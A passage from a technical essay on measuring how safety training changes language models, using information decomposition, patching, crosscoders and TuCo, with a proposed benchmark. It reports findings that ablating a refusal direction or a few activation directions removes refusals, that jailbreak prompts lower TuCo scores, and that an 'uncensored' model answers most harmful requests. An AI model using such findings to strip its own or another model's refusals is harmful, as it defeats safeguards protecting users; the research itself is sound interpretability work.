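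The most useful lesson from this work is to compare checkpoints on the same inputs. Newman and colleagues describe recordings from three macaques in which the share of redundant information rose sharply when the animals reached for an object. The decomposition changed between phases of the task with no training in between. Kay and colleagues found a similar dependence on inputs in a simulated neuron. The dendrite had more unique information when they limited the inputs near the cell body to at most 140 active synapses, but the cell body had more when they allowed 150 or more. Two checkpoints tested on different prompts could likewise give different results even if training had changed nothing.

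Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded attention heads while each model generated its own text. With this method, two checkpoints given the same prompts may still process different text, for example when safety training makes one refuse a prompt that the other answers. The comparison would then mix the effect of training on the heads with the effect of the different text. A researcher can avoid this by having both checkpoints read the same fixed responses.

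Researchers can record activity more completely in a model than in a brain. An electrode reaches one or two points in a cell, and a brain scan averages over many thousands of neurons, but a researcher can save every activation in a model without measurement error. Repeating the same input is less useful in a model, however. A neuron responds differently each time it receives the same current, so repeated trials add information about how reliable its response is. A checkpoint's response to the same prompt doesn't vary, apart from small rounding differences, so only new prompts add to the sample.

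The missing noise also changes what the estimates mean. Noise in a neuron really does destroy information, so a smaller estimate can reflect a real loss. In a network, both checkpoints' activations usually identify the prompt, so nothing is lost in principle. When the target is itself a continuous activation, the lack of noise causes a further problem. Suppose that a target is the sum of two independent Gaussian sources, each with a variance of 1, plus some noise. Under MMI, the amounts in bits are:

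| Variance of the noise | Information from each source | Information from both | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 3.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 7.14 | 6.64 |

As the noise shrinks, each source's information levels off at half a bit, but the synergy keeps growing. Liardi and colleagues note that the synergy becomes infinite when the sources fully determine the target. In a network without noise, a study of this kind would therefore mostly measure numerical precision or the noise the researcher added.

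Some decompositions work without noise, though. In the simulated neuron, the two inputs completely determine the number of spikes, yet Kay and colleagues found with BROJA that 38% of the information was unique to the cell body and none was unique to the dendrite. This works because each source is only one part of the input, and knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The same holds for a within-checkpoint study whose sources are two independent features of a prompt. Without noise, the decomposition fails when each source is a full representation of the whole prompt, as in a cross-checkpoint study without probes or some other restriction.

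Finally, the p-values in the neuron study come from 15 cells that the drug affected separately, while a developer usually has only one model before safety training and one after it. Testing those two checkpoints on thousands of prompts can show precisely how they differ, but not whether the same training would change another model in the same way. To find that out, a developer would have to repeat the training with different starting models, or at least with the data in a different random order. With the test that Kay and colleagues used, the developer would need at least six pairs of checkpoints to get a p-value below 0.05, even if the change were in the same direction every time.

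## From an amount to a location in the network

If a decomposition shows that training removed 0.2 bits about harm, a developer will usually want to know where in the network this happened. Goel and colleagues examined only the final layer in their unlearning audit. Decomposing all layers together is impractical because the number of parts grows too fast as layers are added, so the obvious approach is to compare the checkpoints one layer at a time and plot the results. Such a plot is easy to misread because "where training changed the model" can mean where the weights changed, where the information about the target differs, or where an intervention restores the old behaviour.

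### One edit in a four-layer model

The same violence-and-fraud prompts, half of them harmless, a quarter about violence and a quarter about fraud, now go to a small model with four layers. Each layer after the first receives only the previous layer's output. In checkpoint B, layer 1 sets one flag for violence and another for fraud, layers 2 and 3 copy both flags, and layer 4 makes the model refuse if either flag is set. Training then changes the weights of layer 2 so that it no longer copies the fraud flag, and the resulting checkpoint A answers requests about fraud.

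| Layer | Weights changed | Information about harm in B | Information about harm in A | Unique to B | B's activations restore refusals in A | B's weights restore refusals in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.311 | 0.689 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0.311 | 0.689 | yes | no |
| 4 | no | 1 | 0.311 | 0.689 | yes | no |

(Amounts are in bits, for the target "harmful or not", and hold for every measure with non-negative parts.)

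The loss is the same at layers 2, 3 and 4, although training changed only layer 2. A layer-by-layer profile therefore shows at best where a loss begins. It can't show whether later layers changed too. If training had also stopped layer 3 from copying the fraud flag, the profile would look the same, but putting B's weights back into layer 2 would no longer restore the refusals.

The loss can also begin in a later layer than the edit. Suppose layer 2 in A still copies the fraud flag but writes it where layer 3 doesn't read it. Both flags are still present in layer 2's output, so the loss there is zero. It first appears at layer 3, whose weights did not change.

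In a real transformer, the profile may show no loss. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers can read. The fraud flag from layer 1 would stay in the stream, so every layer of A would still carry the full bit about harm even while the model answered requests about fraud. Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusals showed a similar pattern at the end of the request. A developer could then restore the refusals by editing layer 4 to read the old flag, even though the weights that changed are in layer 2.

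### Restoring behaviour with weights or activations

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's shows where the weights changed, but ordinary fine-tuning changes most of them a little. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which of these changes matter. They copied the tuned model's weights into a base model, one attention head or neuron at a time, and measured how far each copy restored an internal signal for following a particular instruction. They compared the results with activation patching, which copies a component's activation from the tuned model but leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

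When the instruction was to answer in capital letters, activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching ranked neurons in the early layers highest. Removing a few of the highest-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. The two methods also give different results in the four-layer example, where B's activations restore refusals at three layers and B's weights at only one.

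Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, came closer to safety training. The study copied whole layers' activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model. For 80 pairs of responses that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, it measured how much more probable the better response became. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and copying late layers had little effect. This is strange because replacing the last layer's whole output should give the base model almost exactly the tuned model's predictions. The patch may have covered only part of the activations. The study also fitted a regression in which only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and it was negative, so larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains.

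Interventions are an imperfect standard for judging PID, because one intervention could support PID's choice of layer while another contradicts it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that the components researchers find can depend on the type of intervention and how they score it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, an early form of activation patching, did not indicate which layer to edit when changing a stored fact. An edit to one layer could override information in another.

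### Chat formatting that looks like safety training

A chat model normally receives each prompt inside a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. Its base model usually receives plain text. If a researcher follows both conventions, the difference between the two models' activations includes the effect of the markers.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured this effect in three pairs of base and chat models, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. The study compared four contrasts:

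- **Naive:** the chat model with the template, minus the base model without it.
- **Template-matched:** the chat model minus the base model, both with the template.
- **Within the chat model:** the chat model with the template, minus the same model without it.
- **Difference-in-differences:** the template-matched difference for each harmful request, minus the average template-matched difference for harmless questions.

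One outcome was the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the differences, which measures how concentrated the change is. Another was the cosine between the main direction and the refusal direction, ignoring sign, which is 1 when the two lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. Arditi and colleagues defined the refusal direction in 2024 as the chat model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, and showed that removing it stops a model from refusing.

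| Model | Directions, naive | Directions, template-matched | Cosine, naive | Cosine, template-matched | Cosine, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The naive contrast inflated the number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Matching the templates corrected this but didn't recover the refusal direction, because harmful and harmless prompts still shared a large common shift. Subtracting that shift recovered the direction well in Llama and Gemma and moderately in Qwen. But it also raised the number of directions again, to about 41 to 60, so researchers need different contrasts to measure the size of the change and to find its direction.

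Some of the agreement with the refusal direction follows from the arithmetic. The average of the difference-in-differences contrast is

(A's harmful average − A's harmless average) − (B's harmful average − B's harmless average)

The first bracket is the refusal direction, so the cosine would be high even for a contrast that revealed nothing special about safety training, as long as the base model's difference was small or pointed the same way.

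Nakamura also removed the three main directions of the template-matched contrast from a band of middle layers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma and from 96% to 54% in Qwen, but only from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions had almost no effect in any model. In Llama, removing only the second-largest direction left refusals at 99%, so the size of a change was a poor indicator of its importance.

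Formatting would affect PID differently. A constant shift from the template does no harm if each checkpoint has its own probe, but the position of the last token matters. In plain text it is the end of the request, while in a formatted prompt it is the end of the markers, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Comparing last tokens with PID could therefore show a loss or gain that comes only from reading two different positions.

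### Concepts that only seem new

A crosscoder is a dictionary of features trained on the activations of two models at once. For each input, a feature has one strength, f, which both models share. The feature also has a direction in each model, d_B in the original and d_A in the tuned one. Multiplying each feature's direction in a model by its strength and adding the results should reproduce that model's activations. If d_B has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model, much like information unique to A.

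Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these apparently new features were not specific to the tuned model. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original design produced 3,176 "chat-only" features. It keeps the number of active features small by adding a penalty to the training loss:

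penalty = μ × f × (length of d_B + length of d_A)

This penalty causes two kinds of mistake. One is complete shrinkage, in which a concept that is weaker in the base model disappears from it. Suppose that a feature always has strength f and that the correct length of d_B is c. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the penalty:

½ f² (c − length of d_B)² + μ f × (length of d_B)

The minimum is at c − μ/f, or at zero if that is negative. With f = 2 and μ = 0.4, the penalty reduces the length by 0.2, so any concept with a correct length below 0.2 has length zero on the base model's side.

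The other mistake is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. If both directions have length 1, a shared feature adds μf(1 + 1) = 2μf to the penalty. A "base-only" feature and a "chat-only" feature with the same strength together add μf(1 + 0) + μf(0 + 1), which is also 2μf, so the penalty does not favour the single shared feature, which is the correct version.

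Minder and colleagues corrected both faults with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of inputs. It does not penalise length, so it doesn't shrink the weaker direction to zero. It also favours one shared feature for a concept over two separate ones, because the number of features is limited. To check that the supposedly new features were new, they measured how well each one could explain the base model's activations. Most of the "chat-only" features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed this check.

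They also tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over nine tokens near the start of the response, the half of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, this ranking did not identify the features that mattered.

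Even with the improved method, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce contained at least as much of the behavioural difference over full responses as its features did. Also, 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to template markers, so giving both models the same template removes a difference in the input but not the chat model's learned response to the markers.

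In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further on human preferences. They reported a 32.8% increase in features related to safety mechanisms. Such a figure is hard to interpret without a check for shrinkage and decoupling. It also reflects only the number of features, which may differ greatly in how much they affect refusals.

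PID can also understate what the models share and so overstate what is unique to one of them, as complete shrinkage and latent decoupling do. Kleinman and colleagues' method does this when its penalty for disagreement between probes is too strong. In a comparison of layers, the same penalty could cause a larger error in some layers than in others and so give a false location for the change.

### A layer's own change and what it inherits

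In the four-layer example, layers 3 and 4 looked different only because they received different inputs. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, avoid this problem by giving both versions of a layer the same input. At each layer they take the tuned model's current hidden state, x, and compute what each version of the layer would add to it:

Pre-training part = B's layer applied to x

Fine-tuning part = A's layer applied to x − B's layer applied to x

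The two parts add up exactly to what A's layer does. If a layer's weights did not change, its fine-tuning part is zero, however much the earlier layers changed. In the example, only layer 2 would have a non-zero fine-tuning part.

To get one score for a prompt, Nuti and colleagues add up each part over all layers at the last token and compare the lengths of the two sums:

TuCo = length of fine-tuning sum / (length of pre-training sum + length of fine-tuning sum)

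Scaling the fine-tuning part up or down by up to a quarter changed how models answered questions about politics, religion and personality, so this part influences behaviour. Three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, lowered the score. In Llama 2 13B, prompts that got past the refusals scored lower than prompts that did not in 87% of pairs. But the comparison group included prompts without an attack, and the attack strings lowered the score by themselves, so it is unclear how much of the 87% reflects whether a jailbreak succeeded.

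TuCo gives a single number for the whole network, and fine-tuning parts that point in opposite directions cancel when added. The parts for individual layers are more useful for locating the change, but B's layer receives a hidden state that B might never have produced, so its response may reveal little about how B normally works.

A PID study could borrow the idea by feeding A's input to layer 3 through both models' versions of that layer and using the two outputs as the sources, rather than the two models' hidden states. In the four-layer example, doing this at each layer gives 0.689 bits unique to B's version at layer 2 and nothing unique at any other layer, which correctly identifies layer 2 as the edited layer. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real model.

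### Bits without direction or cause

None of these methods measures how much information the two checkpoints share about a property the researcher has chosen. Nakamura counts directions, crosscoders list features, and TuCo compares lengths. PID could show, for example, that training removed 0.1 of the 0.9 bits that B had at layer 15 about whether a request concerns weapons. The unit is the same at every layer and in every model.

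PID could also help with a limitation that Minder and colleagues acknowledge: a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs. A researcher could measure the strength of the same concept in both checkpoints and decompose the information the two readings carry about the type of request. With BROJA, a concept that had switched from one type of request to another would show both a loss and a gain.

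PID does not capture direction. In the version of the example where layer 2 writes the fraud flag in a new place, A stops refusing requests about fraud, but both versions of layer 2 produce outputs with the same information. Even the decomposition with matched inputs therefore shows no loss at any layer. TuCo's fine-tuning part would show the change at layer 2, because the two outputs are different vectors. PID misses it because relabelling invariance makes it ignore all rotations, including those that leave later layers unable to read the information.

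PID also does not test for causation. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) examined whether information can still predict the effect of an intervention. They trained small networks on biased data and measured how much information each connection carried about a protected attribute, such as gender. To do this, they took the most information that a neuron's activity could add to what any group of neurons in the same layer provided, and multiplied it by the connection's strength. This measure includes synergy. Removing connections that carried more information about the attribute generally reduced the bias in the output more.

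This is encouraging, but Venkatesh and colleagues also give two counterexamples. A neuron can carry a lot of information that no later neuron uses, so removing the neuron changes nothing. And a neuron with no information about the target can control whether that information reaches the output. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests only when it detects a chat template. The component that detects the template would carry no information about harm, but removing it would stop the refusals.

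Evidence from image classifiers is less encouraging. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured how much information each channel (a unit in a convolutional layer) carried about the task. This was a less reliable predictor of whether the network could do without the channel than how much of the input the channel captured and how far it overlapped with others in its layer. Measuring redundancy with MMI did not help, because the result had a correlation of 0.99 with the channel's own task information. BROJA's shared information also correlated with the channel's task information, at 0.81 to 0.88.

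Training can even change behaviour without changing how well the activations separate harmful from harmless prompts. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured this separation in 14 models with 16 matched pairs of prompts. Models with less separation tended to comply with more harmful requests (r = −0.55). But one "uncensored" version of Llama complied with 97% of harmful requests even though its activations separated the prompts strongly, by 5.45 standard deviations, in roughly the same direction as the original model's. PID with harmfulness as the target would probably show that this version retained nearly all of the original's information about harmfulness at every layer the study examined.

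### A test with a known answer

Researchers could settle much of this by training a known change into known layers and checking whether PID finds it. There is a precedent in research on memorised text. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, called INJ, that provides a known location against which to test methods. A version for safety training could work as follows:

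1. Start with a model that refuses requests about violence but answers requests about fraud. This is B.
2. Train only three neighbouring layers, keeping all others frozen, until the model does the reverse. This is A. Repeat the training with early, middle and late layers, and at least six times for each.
3. Train the same layers for the same number of steps on unrelated data, to make control models.
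4. Give all the models the same new prompts in the same template, and read the activations at the same tokens.
5. At each layer, compute the loss and gain under MMI and BROJA, both from the models' own hidden states and with matched inputs. Use null models when comparing layers that carry different total amounts of information.
6. Compute simpler measures at the same layers: the accuracy of a probe on each checkpoint, the accuracy of a probe on both together, and the length of TuCo's fine-tuning part.
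7. Put B's weights, and separately B's activations, back into A one layer at a time, and count how many of the old refusals return.

Testing on a model that has swapped which requests it refuses is harder and more useful than testing on one that has stopped refusing, because the total information about harm can stay the same while the behaviour changes completely.

Because the change is known, there is also a correct answer in bits. If the mix of prompts is the same as in the four-layer example, the target has three values and the refusals are perfect, BROJA should again give 0.689 bits lost and 0.689 bits gained by the last layers, and MMI should give zero for both. This design can therefore show whether the choice of measure matters in a real network.

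The researcher should summarise each layer with a score for refusal, such as the output of a probe trained to predict each checkpoint's own answers. A probe trained to recognise violence or fraud would be unsuitable because it would probably find both in every layer of both checkpoints, since the residual stream preserves them. With eight levels per score and a three-way target, the rule of Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 768 prompts, in addition to those used to train the probes.

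For each measure, the estimated location would be the first layer where the measure clearly exceeds its value in the control models. In a model with 32 layers, a random guess would fall within the three trained layers about 9% of the time. PID should do much better than this, but it also has to outperform the simpler measures. A probe trained on both checkpoints together is a strong baseline because it can detect an exchange of signals without any redundancy measure. A separate comparison of each checkpoint's scores for violence and for fraud is also a strong baseline.

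The interventions need controls as well. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested candidate neurons against 300 others from similar layers. It replaced each neuron's activation with that neuron's average over safe prompts instead of zero. Setting activations to zero can push a model into a state it never normally enters. The paper also repeated the search after each round to find backup neurons that take over when others fail. With such backups, restoring or removing a single layer may have little effect even if training changed that layer.

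In Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, removing the neurons that held one memorised sequence often affected others too. So when B's weights restore refusals about violence, the researcher should also measure refusals in other categories, because a patch could restore the old refusals by making the model refuse everything, which would not locate the trained change.
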